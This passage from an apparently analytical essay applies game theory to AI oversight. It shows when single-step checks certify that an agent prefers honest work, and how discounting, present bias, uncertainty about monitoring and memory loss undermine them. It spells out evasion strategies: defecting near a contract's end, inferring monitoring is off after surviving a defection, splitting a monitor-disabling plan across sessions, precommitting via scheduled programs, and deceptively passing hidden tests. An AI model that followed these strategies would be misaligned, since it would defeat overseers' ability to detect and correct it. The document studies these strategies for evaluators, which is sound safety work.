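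Bruyère and colleagues also mention in passing a way to deal with endless plans. A third party could punish each deviation with a small, fixed probability, so a player who deviated infinitely often would certainly be punished eventually. They compare this to the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which temporarily denies good bandwidth to users who break its rules. The idea works in the average-payoff game above if the punishment is permanent shutdown. Suppose the overseer now has a 1% chance of catching each defection. A single defection lowers the agent's expected average from 1 to 0.99. Defecting forever leads to certain shutdown and an average of 0, however large D is.

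The chance of detection has to stay above some fixed level, though. Suppose that the agent gets better at hiding, so that the chance is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Each defection still carries some risk of permanent shutdown, so each one by itself lowers the expected average, and "always honest" passes every check. But the chance of escaping detection for ever is

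> (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

With D = 3, an agent that defects in every period has an even chance of averaging 3 or 0, so its expected average is 1.5, which is better than honesty. Any plan with a finite number of defections is worse than honesty.

### Deployments that end

All these examples need an infinite future, which no real deployment has, since contracts expire and companies replace their models. A final date restores the principle, as the proof showed. But if an endless plan was profitable, setting a final date may make a profitable plan detectable at the last decision without removing it.

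Suppose the centipede ends after 100 moves, and both players get 1 if player 2 continues at move 100. The same policies as before now fail one check out of 100. At move 100, player 2 would get 1/100 by stopping and 1 by continuing. The check at move 98 still passes, because continuing there and stopping at move 100 would pay 1/100 instead of 1/98. The game normally ends at move 2, so the only failure is 98 moves after the last move an observer would see. Similarly, if the agent that can postpone its audit has a one-year contract and escapes the audit when the contract ends, only the check on the last day fails. An evaluator who didn't check the final decision would see every check pass, as in the infinite game.

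A deadline changes the other examples in different ways. If the agent cares about its average over 365 days instead of forever, each undetected defection raises that average by 2/365, or about 0.005. The check fails every day, but so narrowly that an evaluator with imperfect measurements might miss it. For the gambler, a deadline removes the profitable plan, and doubling for up to a hundred bets is worth −6.24.

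The principle applies if the agent's decisions end, even if its payoffs continue. An agent that acts for a year but cares about the next thousand years still has a last decision. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's exemption for players who move finitely often holds even with infinitely many such players, so it would cover an endless series of agents with one-year contracts. The theorem then rules out any one agent gaining by changing its policy alone, but all of them might still gain by changing together.

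A fixed end date can also make honesty unprofitable. With γ = 0.9, a detection probability of 0.5 and D = 5, "always honest" passed in the endless honest-work game because defecting gained 4 but lost 4.5 in expected future earnings. In the last month of a contract, the agent has no future earnings to lose, so defecting still gains it 4 and the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it.

Working back from the end gives the agent's best policy. Let Vₖ be the most it can earn with k months left, starting from V₀ = 0. Then

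> Vₖ = max(1 + 0.9Vₖ₋₁, 5 + 0.45Vₖ₋₁).

The first option is honest work and the second is defection. Honesty is better only if Vₖ₋₁ is at least 8.89. With one to five months left, V is 5, 7.25, 8.26, 8.72 and 8.92, so the agent does best by working honestly until the last five months and then defecting in each of them. Under a contract from January to December, it would work honestly through July and then defect every month from August until the overseer caught it or the contract ended. This plan is worth 9.48 in January, compared with 7.18 for honest work all year.

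The evaluator would find that "always honest" fails, but could easily misread the result. The policy fails its check in all twelve months, including January, because the check compares one defection followed by honest work with honest work throughout. But the agent's best plan is to wait, because it has more to lose from an early shutdown if it intends to profit from defecting later.

A deployment that ends at random has no known last month. If its chance of ending is the same in each period, the agent weights future payoffs by the chance that it will still be running to collect them. An agent with no time preference of its own and a 1% chance of termination per day therefore behaves as if γ were 0.99. As long as its daily payoffs stay within fixed bounds, continuity at infinity holds, and so does the one-shot deviation principle. Continuity may fail if the chance of termination falls over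 time. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all deployments would never end.

### How far ahead the evaluator has to look

Even where the theorem holds, its guarantee may depend on a very distant future. Suppose the best and worst payoffs in a single period differ by 1. Then everything after the first T periods can change the total by at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). If the evaluator is willing to overlook a gain of 0.1, and T is large enough that this bound is 0.1 or less, checking every history in the first T periods is enough to show that no plan gains more than 0.1.

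| γ | Periods to check | If a period is a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | Six weeks |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1.9 years |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 25 years |

A tolerance of 0.1 is stricter for a patient agent because its honest work has a larger total value. But even if the tolerance is always 1% of that total, the number of periods still grows quickly, from 44 to 459 to 4,603. The length of a period also makes a large difference. If the agent takes one action per minute, 9,206 periods last less than a week.

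A horizon of 688 periods is manageable if the histories fall into a few kinds, as in the original honest-work game, where one comparison covered all of them. If every history were of a different kind, two possible actions per day would produce about 10²⁰⁷ kinds by day 688. With a 1% chance of termination per day, every deployment eventually ends. The average one lasts 100 days, and only about one in a thousand reaches day 688, but an evaluator who wants to rule out gains above 0.1 still has to look that far ahead.

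Random termination can shorten the horizon for a very patient agent. If γ is 0.999 and the daily chance of termination is 1%, the combined factor is 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.989, and the horizon falls from 9,206 days to 617. But termination that doesn't depend on behavior also reduces what the agent can lose by defecting. In the monthly game with γ = 0.9 and a detection probability of 0.5, a 1% monthly chance of termination lowers the threshold for D from 5.5 to 5.09, so honesty still passes at D = 5, but a 2% chance lowers it to 4.74, and honesty fails.

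These calculations also assume that the agent can't affect its chance of termination. In Saklakov's model of confrontation, the agent can take a one-time loss to remove the risk of shutdown permanently. If an agent with no time preference could do that, its future would again be endless, and the evaluator could no longer rely on the chance of termination to reduce the weight of distant payoffs.

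## Does a learned agent weigh the future consistently?

So far we could choose γ, but an evaluator has to find its value for a real agent. The honest-work check depends on the agent's patience and on the chance of early termination, which acts as a further discount. The agent's choices reveal how patient it is, though they may show no stable degree of patience. Any discount factor the developers used in training is easy to mistake for γ, but it determines neither the agent's patience nor the chance of termination.

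### What the training algorithm discounts

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. One attempt is an *episode*. From any step in it, the algorithm adds up the rewards still to come as

> R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

This looks like the payoff sum in the honest-work game, but developers choose γ here for other reasons. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which means no discounting. The model often gets a single reward at the end, so a lower γ would make longer correct answers worth less. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step and γ is 0.99, the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer shrinks by a factor of about 23,000 at the first token. *Exploiting Tree Structure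 for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the same reason for usually setting γ to 1.

Training for long tasks with many actions is similar. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) assumes γ = 1, so that only the final outcome counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. That formula has no discount factor in it. (GRPO's name for this score is "advantage", but it compares whole attempts, not single actions as A(h, a) does.)

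These agents may not be perfectly patient. The training discount determines how much credit an action gets for rewards later in the same episode, and rewards after the episode don't count at all. Suppose every training task takes at most a few hours. Training might produce an agent that gives June the same weight as March, one that gives no weight to anything beyond the current task, or one with no settled way of weighing one month against another. All three could have earned the same rewards in training.

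A training discount below 1 wouldn't settle whether an agent weighs the future consistently either. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tried GRPO on classical control problems and found that γ = 0.99 often gave the best results. In that setting, engineers tune γ to make learning work well. The trained agent may act as if it discounts by 1% per step in the environment where it learned, but an evaluator can't infer from this how it would treat a month's delay in another environment.

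The unit of time also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, distinguishes the discount an agent applies between rounds of offers, which the experimenters set in the prompt, from the discount the agent's company applies to real time. A round takes seconds, so if an agent follows an instruction to discount by 10% per round, we learn nothing about its γ per month.

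### Impatience or a short future

An agent that takes a quick reward may be impatient, or it may expect the interaction to end. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a simulated job search. Each day the model, playing an unemployed worker, receives a benefit and a wage offer. It can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or reject it and wait for another. The prompt also states a probability p that the worker dies each day, so the effective discount factor is γ(1 − p), where γ reflects impatience alone.

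Suppose, for example, that the benefit is 0 and each day's offer is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Rejecting a 10 makes sense only if γ(1 − p) is above 2/3. A model that rejects 10 therefore shows a γ above 0.67 if p is 0, or above 0.74 if p is 10%. An experimenter can narrow the range by varying the wages and p.

This works only if the model rejects every wage below the benefit and has a single cutoff wage, accepting offers above it and rejecting those below. Cook and colleagues, who mainly studied open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, recovered discount factors from the models' job-search choices. But those choices fitted the theory less consistently than the same models' choices about dividing a sum of money, and the preferences they implied were more fragile.

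A combined factor of 0.9 can come from impatience or from a 10% monthly chance of termination, and the difference matters if the overseer tries to lower that chance. If the agent isn't impatient and the overseer halves the chance of termination, the combined factor rises to 0.95 and the highest safe D rises from 5.5 to 10.5. If the whole 10% is impatience, the overseer has no chance of termination to lower, so the combined factor and the highest safe D stay the same.

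### A certificate for an unknown γ

An evaluator who can't measure γ can still say for which values the check passes. Rearranging the honest-work condition for a detection probability q gives

> γ ≥ (D − 1)/(D − 1 + q).

| Payoff from defection, D | Lowest passing γ, q = 0.5 | Lowest passing γ, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
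| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A lower bound on patience is therefore enough in this game. If q is 0.5 and the evaluator can show that γ is at least 0.85, the certificate covers any D up to 3.83.

In Saklakov's model, where patience favors confrontation, the evaluator instead needs an upper bound on γ. The earlier plan, with three preparations and a final act worth 20, beats honesty from the start if γ is between about 0.24 and 0.95, so learning that the agent is "fairly patient" would not rule it out. Below that range the final act is too far off to justify the preparations, and above it an endless honest job is worth more than a single reward of 20.

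### When the agent's ranking of plans changes

The argument so far assumes that the agent discounts future payoffs by a constant factor γ. Such an agent compares a payoff in June with one in July the same way in January as it does in June. Ray's consistency assumption requires this kind of agreement between dates, and the proof of the one-shot deviation principle relied on it at every step that undid a change.

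Present bias breaks it. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which payoffs now and in later periods get the weights

> 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

with β between 0 and 1. Take β = 1/2 and γ = 1, so that every future payoff counts for half. Such an agent takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, since 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5. It also favors 15 in 31 days over 10 in 30 days, by 7.5 to 5. When day 30 comes, it reverses that choice.

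Suppose this agent can carry out a two-step plan. The setup gives a reward of −1 now, the follow-through gives −5 next period, and the plan yields 8 in the period after that. The policy under test is to do nothing.

| Deviation from doing nothing | Value at the start | Value when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|
| Setup alone | −1 | −1 |
| Follow-through, once the setup is in place | ½ × (−5 + 8) = +1.5 | −5 + ½ × 8 = −1 |
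| Both steps | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 | |

Doing nothing is the better choice in every one-shot check. The setup alone loses 1, and the follow-through also loses 1 when the agent would have to carry it out. Yet at the start, the whole plan is worth 0.5 more than doing nothing. The game has three periods and small payoffs, so a failure of continuity at infinity doesn't explain this discrepancy. The evaluator has also checked every history, including the off-path one after the setup.

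The proof fails at the step that undoes the follow-through. Undoing it raises the agent's payoff in the second period from −1 to 0 but lowers the plan's value at the start from 0.5 to −1. This can't happen with a constant γ, because the follow-through's value at the start is γ times its value a period later, so the two have the same sign. The plan would then be profitable only for γ above about 0.78, and at any such γ the follow-through would fail its own check.

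### Would the agent carry out the plan?

The economist Robert Strotz analyzed this problem in 1955, in "Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization". His two answers were precommitment, in which a person restricts their own later choices, and consistent planning, in which the person picks the best plan among those they will actually follow. Later economists, including Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in 1999, distinguished *naive* agents, who don't foresee their change of mind, from *sophisticated* ones, who do.

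A naive agent in the example accepts a loss of 1 for the setup, expecting to finish, and then quits, so its overseer sees an aborted attempt. A sophisticated agent never starts. An agent that can bind its later self carries out the whole plan, and at the start it would give up as much as 0.5 for that ability.

An AI agent might be able to commit itself to a plan in advance. It could schedule a program to carry out the later step automatically, or hand that step to another agent. It could also leave an instruction in a memory file, but this binds the later run only if the agent then follows the instruction without weighing the costs again.

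The evaluator can fix this by including actions that commit the agent to later steps. If "do the setup and schedule the follow-through" counts as one action, it is a one-shot deviation worth 0.5, and doing nothing correctly fails the check at the start. The false pass occurred because the evaluator's model assumed that the agent had to decide again at every step. So for an agent that may be present-biased, the evaluator has to know what the agent can schedule, delegate or store.

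When an agent cannot commit to its future actions, economists often treat the agent at each date as a separate player, a "self" with its own preferences. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak studied successive generations this way in 1968, and David Laibson applied the idea to individual savers in 1997. A policy that passes every one-shot check is then an equilibrium among the selves, since each self controls only one action. But passing shows only that no self would gain by changing its own action, and more than one policy may have this property.

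The honest-work game has two. Let γ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and β = 1/2. Present bias lowers the highest D at which "always honest" passes from 5.5 to 3.25, because defection pays at once and the punishment comes later. At D = 3 the policy still passes, but look at what the current self gets:

| What later selves do | Honest now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Always work honestly | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Always defect | 3.45 | 4.23 |

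Honesty is better now if later selves will be honest, but defection is better if they will defect, because the job is then less worth protecting. "Always defect" therefore passes every check as well, even though each self would be better off if all of them were honest. Both policies pass for any D between about 1.7 and 3.25. For a consistent agent (β = 1), both pass only when D is exactly at the threshold of 5.5, so a pass at D = 3 rules out permanent defection.

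### Measurements in language models

The most direct way to measure time preference is to offer choices between less money sooner and more money later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test of this kind that psychologists use on people. The score is a discount rate k, conventionally defined so that an amount A received after d days is worth A/(1 + kd) today.

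| Respondent | k | Implied value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

By this test, the models are several times more patient than people. A second test of the two Qwen models gave different results. For each question, the experimenters varied the delayed amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point where the model switched between the two. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, they found a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, seven times the questionnaire figure. When it wrote out its reasoning first, they found one for only 10. It once chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week, and its answer to a smaller delayed amount on the same question mentioned inflation.

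The gap is large enough to change whether an agent is certified. If we treat the discount over the first 30 days as a monthly γ, the questionnaire gives Qwen3-4B a γ of 0.93 and a safe D of up to 7.7 in the honest-work game with q = 0.5. The median switching point gives a γ of 0.65 and a safe D of up to 1.9. At D = 5, the agent therefore passes if we use the questionnaire and fails if we use the switching point.

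Some of the answers fit no discount rate. Told to play a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B took $47 now over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and it gave nearly the same written reasoning both times. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately and described this as practice in impulse control.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found similar problems with a larger grid of choices, such as $11 today or $25 in 7 days. They varied the amounts, used delays of up to 180 days, showed many pairs in both orders, and estimated how likely each model was to wait for a given delay and premium. A longer delay should require a larger premium, but for Qwen3-4B it required a smaller one, which neither a γ between 0 and 1 nor present bias can produce. Most of the other models also failed to show the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B did show it, but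 its estimated trade-off between delay and premium depended on whether its "thinking" mode was on.

Stronger models are more consistent, at least on an easier test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with 960 prompts per model. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly by choosing whichever option appeared first in the prompt. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. This is good evidence that they can apply a stated deadline, but a model with any discount factor γ could do that perfectly.

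Variation in patience between runs matters even if the agent looks patient on average. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* shows that an agent whose discount factor changes at random from period to period can reverse its choices like a present-biased agent. Suppose the factor is 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.65. When it is 0.4, the agent weighs the future like a present-biased agent with β = 0.62. A language model whose patience depends on the wording of a prompt could behave this way without any built-in present bias.

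### From stated choices to conduct

Answers about money are relevant if the agent's job is to give financial advice, but they are weak evidence of the γ in the honest-work game. No one pays the model, it doesn't wait out the delay, and dollars may have nothing to do with whatever its training has led it to pursue.

The models may also be imitating human answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain its choices replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where a typical impatient human would switch. Such explanations can be wrong, but other results also suggest imitation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several older models six questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, while the more advanced Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

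Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, observed choices as agents made them. The agents, all Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, could end the game at any step for a reward of 1 or hold out for about 20 steps and get 2. The agent took the smaller reward in 24% of 19,200 runs, and in about half of those it did so at the first decision.

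With a constant γ, waiting 20 steps for twice the reward is worthwhile if γ is at least 0.966 per step. Waiting becomes easier to justify as the larger reward gets closer, so an agent that waits at the start should wait to the end. This also holds under present bias or any other fixed discount curve that falls with delay. Yet in about 12% of runs, the agent waited at first and stopped waiting later. Some of these agents could see their peers stop waiting, which may have influenced them, and some of the switching may be randomness in the model's output. An evaluator who inferred γ from the first few steps of these runs would have mispredicted the later ones.

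The role assigned in the prompt had a much larger effect than any patience an evaluator could attribute to the model itself. The odds of giving in at a given step were 66 times as high for agents told to play a child as for those told to play an adult. When the experimenters removed both the ages and the instructions about craving sweets, almost every agent held out. A γ measured under one set of instructions may therefore not apply under another.

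Even an agent's behavior can have several explanations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play shared-resource and public-goods games lasting one to five rounds. They jointly estimated each model's discount factor, its concern for others, its rate of random choices, and the probability that it considers only the current round. A small contribution to a common fund could reflect any of these, and they acknowledge that their method can't separate them uniquely.

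They also compared the games with one-off questions about generosity and the environment. Models without an assigned role weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally when answering the questions, but gave the partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Estimates from one game were a better guide to choices in another. They generally predicted those choices about as well as, or better than, assuming that the model would act optimally on its instructions. This is a reason to measure patience in tasks that resemble the deployment, though five rounds are few for an agent that will run for months.

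How far ahead an agent looks can matter as much as its discount factor. In the honest-work game, an agent that considers only the current period will defect whenever D is above 1. If an agent considers only the current period in one decision out of ten, an evaluator who measured its γ correctly in the other nine could certify it at D = 5, and it would still defect about once every ten months.

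## What changes when the agent cannot tell a test from deployment or forgets its past?

In the honest-work game, the agent knew that the overseer had a 50% chance of detecting each defection, whatever had happened before, so the agent had nothing to learn. A real agent may be unsure whether anyone is watching, and the gain it expects from a deviation then depends on what it believes.

Suppose the overseer's monitoring is either always on, detecting every defection, or always off, detecting none. The agent can't tell which and considers both equally likely. The payoffs are as before, with γ = 0.9 and D = 5. A first defection still has a 50% chance of leading to shutdown, so defecting once and then working honestly is still worth 9.5, compared with 10 for always working honestly.

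The difference is that an agent that defects and survives learns that monitoring is off, because the overseer would otherwise have shut it down. It can then defect forever without risk.

| Plan, with D = 5 | Separate 50% chance each time | Monitoring always on or always off |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 10 |
| Defect once, then honest | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Defect twice, then honest | 9.28 | 11.30 |
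| Defect until shutdown | 9.09 | 27.50 |

In the second case, defecting until shutdown is worth 5.5D, which beats honesty whenever D is above 1.82. The threshold was 5.5 when each defection carried a separate risk.

### What the agent must believe for the checks to work

Single-step checks can find this plan at the off-path history in which the agent has defected once and is still running. The agent now knows that monitoring is off, so defecting again and then working honestly is worth 5 + 9 = 14, and "always honest" fails the check by 4.

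But suppose the evaluator's model leaves the agent's belief at 50% after the first defection. A second defection then appears to be worth 9.5, and the check passes. Every other check passes too, because the model doesn't distinguish between histories. The evaluator has checked every history in a game with discounted payoffs but missed a plan that almost triples the agent's payoff.

This mistake is easy to make at off-path histories. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, divides by the probability of what has happened. Under "always honest" a defection has probability zero, so the rule is undefined after one. The weakest definitions of equilibrium with hidden information therefore leave off-path beliefs unrestricted. In *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) object that such a definition adds little to Nash equilibrium and doesn't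 even guarantee subgame perfection.

In this case, though, the agent reached the history through its own choice. The choice is no evidence about the monitoring, but surviving is. If b is the agent's earlier belief that monitoring is on, and s₁ and s₀ are its chances of surviving a defection with monitoring on and off, its new belief should be

> b′ = bs₁/(bs₁ + (1 − b)s₀).

Here s₁ is 0, so b′ is 0.

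*The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996) shows that single-step checks are enough in games with hidden information if beliefs satisfy a condition called pre-consistency. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (Perea, 2002) weakens this condition to updating consistency and proves that the weaker condition is also necessary. If beliefs violate updating consistency, then for some payoffs a policy passes every single-step check even though a longer plan would do better.

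Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, states a similar condition in two parts. First, a player doesn't change its plan for decisions it hasn't reached yet. Second, between one of its decisions and the next, it updates its beliefs about the other players and chance by Bayes' rule, unless it had considered the moves by them that lead to the next decision impossible. Watson proves that in finite games where players remember their past, checking single-step changes is then as good as checking every possible change to the rest of the plan. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, instead compares whole continuations, which makes the extra condition unnecessary.

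The proof needs this condition for much the same reason it needed consistent discounting. A plan's value at the start is an average of its values at later histories, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one. If the agent's later beliefs imply different weights, undoing a change can look harmless at the later history but still lower the plan's value at the start.

The condition doesn't determine what an agent should believe after seeing something it had thought impossible. Merotto and Wolitzky give an example with three firms, each of which earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5 if it invests and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, all three invest. Suppose firm C sees that firm B hasn't invested but can't observe firm A. If C regards B's choice as an isolated mistake, it expects to earn 0.5 by investing. If it suspects that a shock has hit both A and B, it expects to lose 0.5.

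An agent might face the same question if it was certain that two monitors were always running and then found one down. It could conclude that the other is still running, or that an outage has stopped both. Single-step checks work under either belief but may give different results, so the evaluator must find out which belief the agent would form or run the checks for both.

### Plans that span a loss of memory

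The theorems above assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. AI agents often do forget. An operator may clear an agent's context (the text it works from) or run several copies that can't see each other's work. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds cases where developers want an agent to forget. For example, a driving assistant may need to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to keep data about that person.

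Suppose an agent chooses between left and right twice. It knows whether it is making the first or second choice, but at the second it has forgotten what it chose at the first.

| | Second choice: left | Second choice: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First choice: right** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice. The policy "both left" earns 1, and changing only the first choice or only the second earns 0. The policy therefore passes every single-step check, although "both right" would earn 2. It would still pass if "both right" earned 2 million, so a passing policy can fall short of the best one by any amount.

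If the agent remembered its first choice, the checks would catch this. The agent could choose differently after left and after right, so the evaluator would also check the history in which it had gone right first. Going right again is worth 2 there and going left is worth 0, so a policy of going left would fail. An agent that forgets its first choice has to act the same way in both histories, so the evaluator cannot change the agent's action in just one of them.

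Left could stand for following the rules, and right for carrying out half of a plan to disable a monitor. The overseer notices either half unless the other is also in place. An agent whose memory the operator clears between sessions could then pass every check on "always follow the rules" even though a two-session plan would give it a higher payoff. To carry out such a plan, the agent would need to settle on it in advance or work it out separately in each session. If it could leave itself a note, it would have a memory again, and the evaluator could check what it does after reading the note.

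If we treat the two decisions as separate selves, as with the present-biased agent, "both left" and "both right" are each an equilibrium between them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such equilibria as relaxations of optimal play.

The evaluator could instead search for the agent's best policy directly, but this can be very hard. Efficient methods exist for a single agent with perfect recall. For forgetful agents, Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can approximate a forgetful agent's best payoff as closely as desired. This holds even in games at most three moves long where all of the agent's decisions look the same to it.

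Forgetting can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In a penalty shoot-out described in the 2024 paper, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two match. If the shooter favors one side, the goalkeeper will guard it. If the goalkeeper picks sides at random, the shooter does best by picking the same side every time, because random choices often fail to match. No pair of policies is stable unless the shooter can coordinate the two choices with something like a shared coin toss, which would be a form of memory.

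### The absent-minded driver

Unlike the agent in the last example, identical copies given identical prompts may not know which decision they are making. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In the 2024 version, the driver reaches up to three intersections that look the same and can't remember how many came before. Turning off at the third gives a payoff of 6, and every other outcome gives 0.

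A driver who always turns off leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. One who never turns off also gets 0. The driver does better by choosing at random. If c is the probability of continuing at each intersection, the expected payoff is

> 6c²(1 − c),

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 0.89.

The policy "always turn off" passes the test if a deviation happens only once, because a driver who continues past the first intersection turns off at the second and still gets 0. It fails if a deviation changes the driver's behavior at every intersection that looks the same, because switching to c = 2/3 then gains 0.89.

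Philosophers and game theorists disagree about which comparison a rational driver should make. Under *causal decision theory*, the driver evaluates an action by its effects. Continuing now doesn't cause the driver to continue later, so the driver treats the other decisions as fixed. Under *evidential decision theory*, the driver evaluates an action by what it is evidence for, and continuing at one intersection is good evidence that the driver will continue at another that looks exactly the same.

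The two theories also need different beliefs about where the driver is. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the causal driver weights each intersection by how often the policy reaches it. At c = 2/3, the expected numbers of visits are 1, 2/3 and 4/9, which gives probabilities of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19. Turning off now pays only at the third intersection, so it is worth 6 × 4/19 = 1.26. Continuing once and then returning to the policy is worth

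> 9/19 × 1.33 + 6/19 × 2 + 4/19 × 0 = 1.26.

The causal driver therefore has no reason to deviate from the best policy. The evidential driver has no reason to either, because any other value of c lowers its expected payoff.

The best policy always passes both tests if each theory is paired with the right beliefs. But the causal test also accepts "always turn off", while the evidential test rejects it. Changing all identical copies at once is the stricter test for an evaluator who wants to know whether the copies could gain by acting together. It would still accept "both left" in the earlier example, because the agent there knows which decision it faces and can change one without the other. If the two sessions looked identical to the agent, switching both to right would count as one change, and "both left" would fail.

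### Why hide that a task is a test?

The driver's problem also applies to testing an AI agent. Suppose the first two intersections are tests and the third is deployment. Continuing means behaving well, and turning off the road means defecting. The agent achieves its goal only if it behaves well in both tests and defects in deployment.

In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, the economists Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen study a general version, which they call the deceptive alignment game. An overseer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy an agent for one real task. The agent is misaligned with probability π. A misaligned agent gets R if it defects in deployment, −1 if it behaves, and 0 if the overseer doesn't deploy it. The overseer gets G from good behavior in deployment and −1 from a defection. The overseer cannot punish the agent afterwards.

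If the agent can recognize the tests, it behaves in all of them and then defects, so they are worthless. If every task looks the same and it remembers none of them, it can only pick one probability p of behaving and use it throughout. Suppose that the overseer deploys only agents with a perfect test record. A misaligned agent's expected payoff is then

> pᴺ × (R − (R + 1)p),

the chance of passing multiplied by the value of being in deployment. It is highest at

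> p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 9, the agent's best choices are as follows:

| Tests | Probability of behaving, p | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.001% |

Hiding the tests has two effects. The *screening effect* is that misaligned agents sometimes defect in a test and reveal themselves. The *disciplining effect* is that those that pass usually behave in deployment too, because they can't tell that the tests are over. Adding tests makes a misaligned agent more likely to behave in each one, but its chance of passing them all still falls towards zero. The agent never behaves more than 90% of the time, because if it did, deployment would be worth less to it than no deployment.

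The overseer may even profit from an agent it knows to be misaligned. With G = 1, deployment breaks even for the overseer if the agent behaves half the time, and a misaligned agent with R = 9 will tolerate behaving up to 90% of the time. The overseer can therefore promise to deploy any agent that behaves in just under 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned agent then does best to stay slightly above the cutoff, and deploying it is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the overseer. (If R is at most 1/G, no such bargain exists, and the overseer can do no better than screening out misaligned agents.)

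The overseer must be able to commit to this rule. Otherwise, it would want to deploy the agent after the tests regardless of its record, and an agent that foresaw this would have no reason to behave. Without commitment, the overseer's highest possible payoff is what it would get by deploying only aligned agents. Screening can still achieve that payoff.

An overseer could also keep an agent with a perfect memory guessing by randomizing the number of tests. With π = 0.5, G = 1 and R = 9, the most the overseer can earn, or approach with many tests, is:

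| | Agent forgets | Agent remembers, random number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer can commit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overseer can't commit | 0.5 | 0 |

The 0 comes from reasoning backwards. After the largest possible number of tests, an agent that remembers them knows it is in deployment, so it defects. The overseer foresees this and won't deploy at that point. That makes the task before it the last one that could be real, and so on back to the first task. So the tests give the overseer no more than it would get by deciding without them.

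### The cost of forgetting

Forgetting makes these tests informative, but it also removes the guarantee behind single-step checks. Consider the policy "always defect" with ten tests and R = 9. The agent fails the first test and earns 0. If it behaves once and then returns to the policy, it fails the second test and again earns 0. The policy therefore passes the causal check, even though the agent's best policy is to behave 82% of the time, which gets it into deployment in 13% of cases. An evaluator who relied on the check might wrongly expect misaligned agents to fail immediately.

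If the agent remembered the tests, the one-shot deviation principle would apply again. The checks would correctly identify the agent's best policy, which would be to behave in every test and defect in deployment, but running the tests would no longer reveal that it defects.

In a game this simple, the evaluator can find the best p from the formula without single-step checks. In larger games, it may help to let the agent remember everything within a session and forget only between sessions. If the agent's behavior in other sessions is held fixed, each session is then an ordinary decision problem, and single-step checks cover any change of plan within it as long as the beliefs are right. They don't cover plans that need several sessions, such as disabling half of a monitor in one session and the other half in another, so the evaluator must check for those separately.

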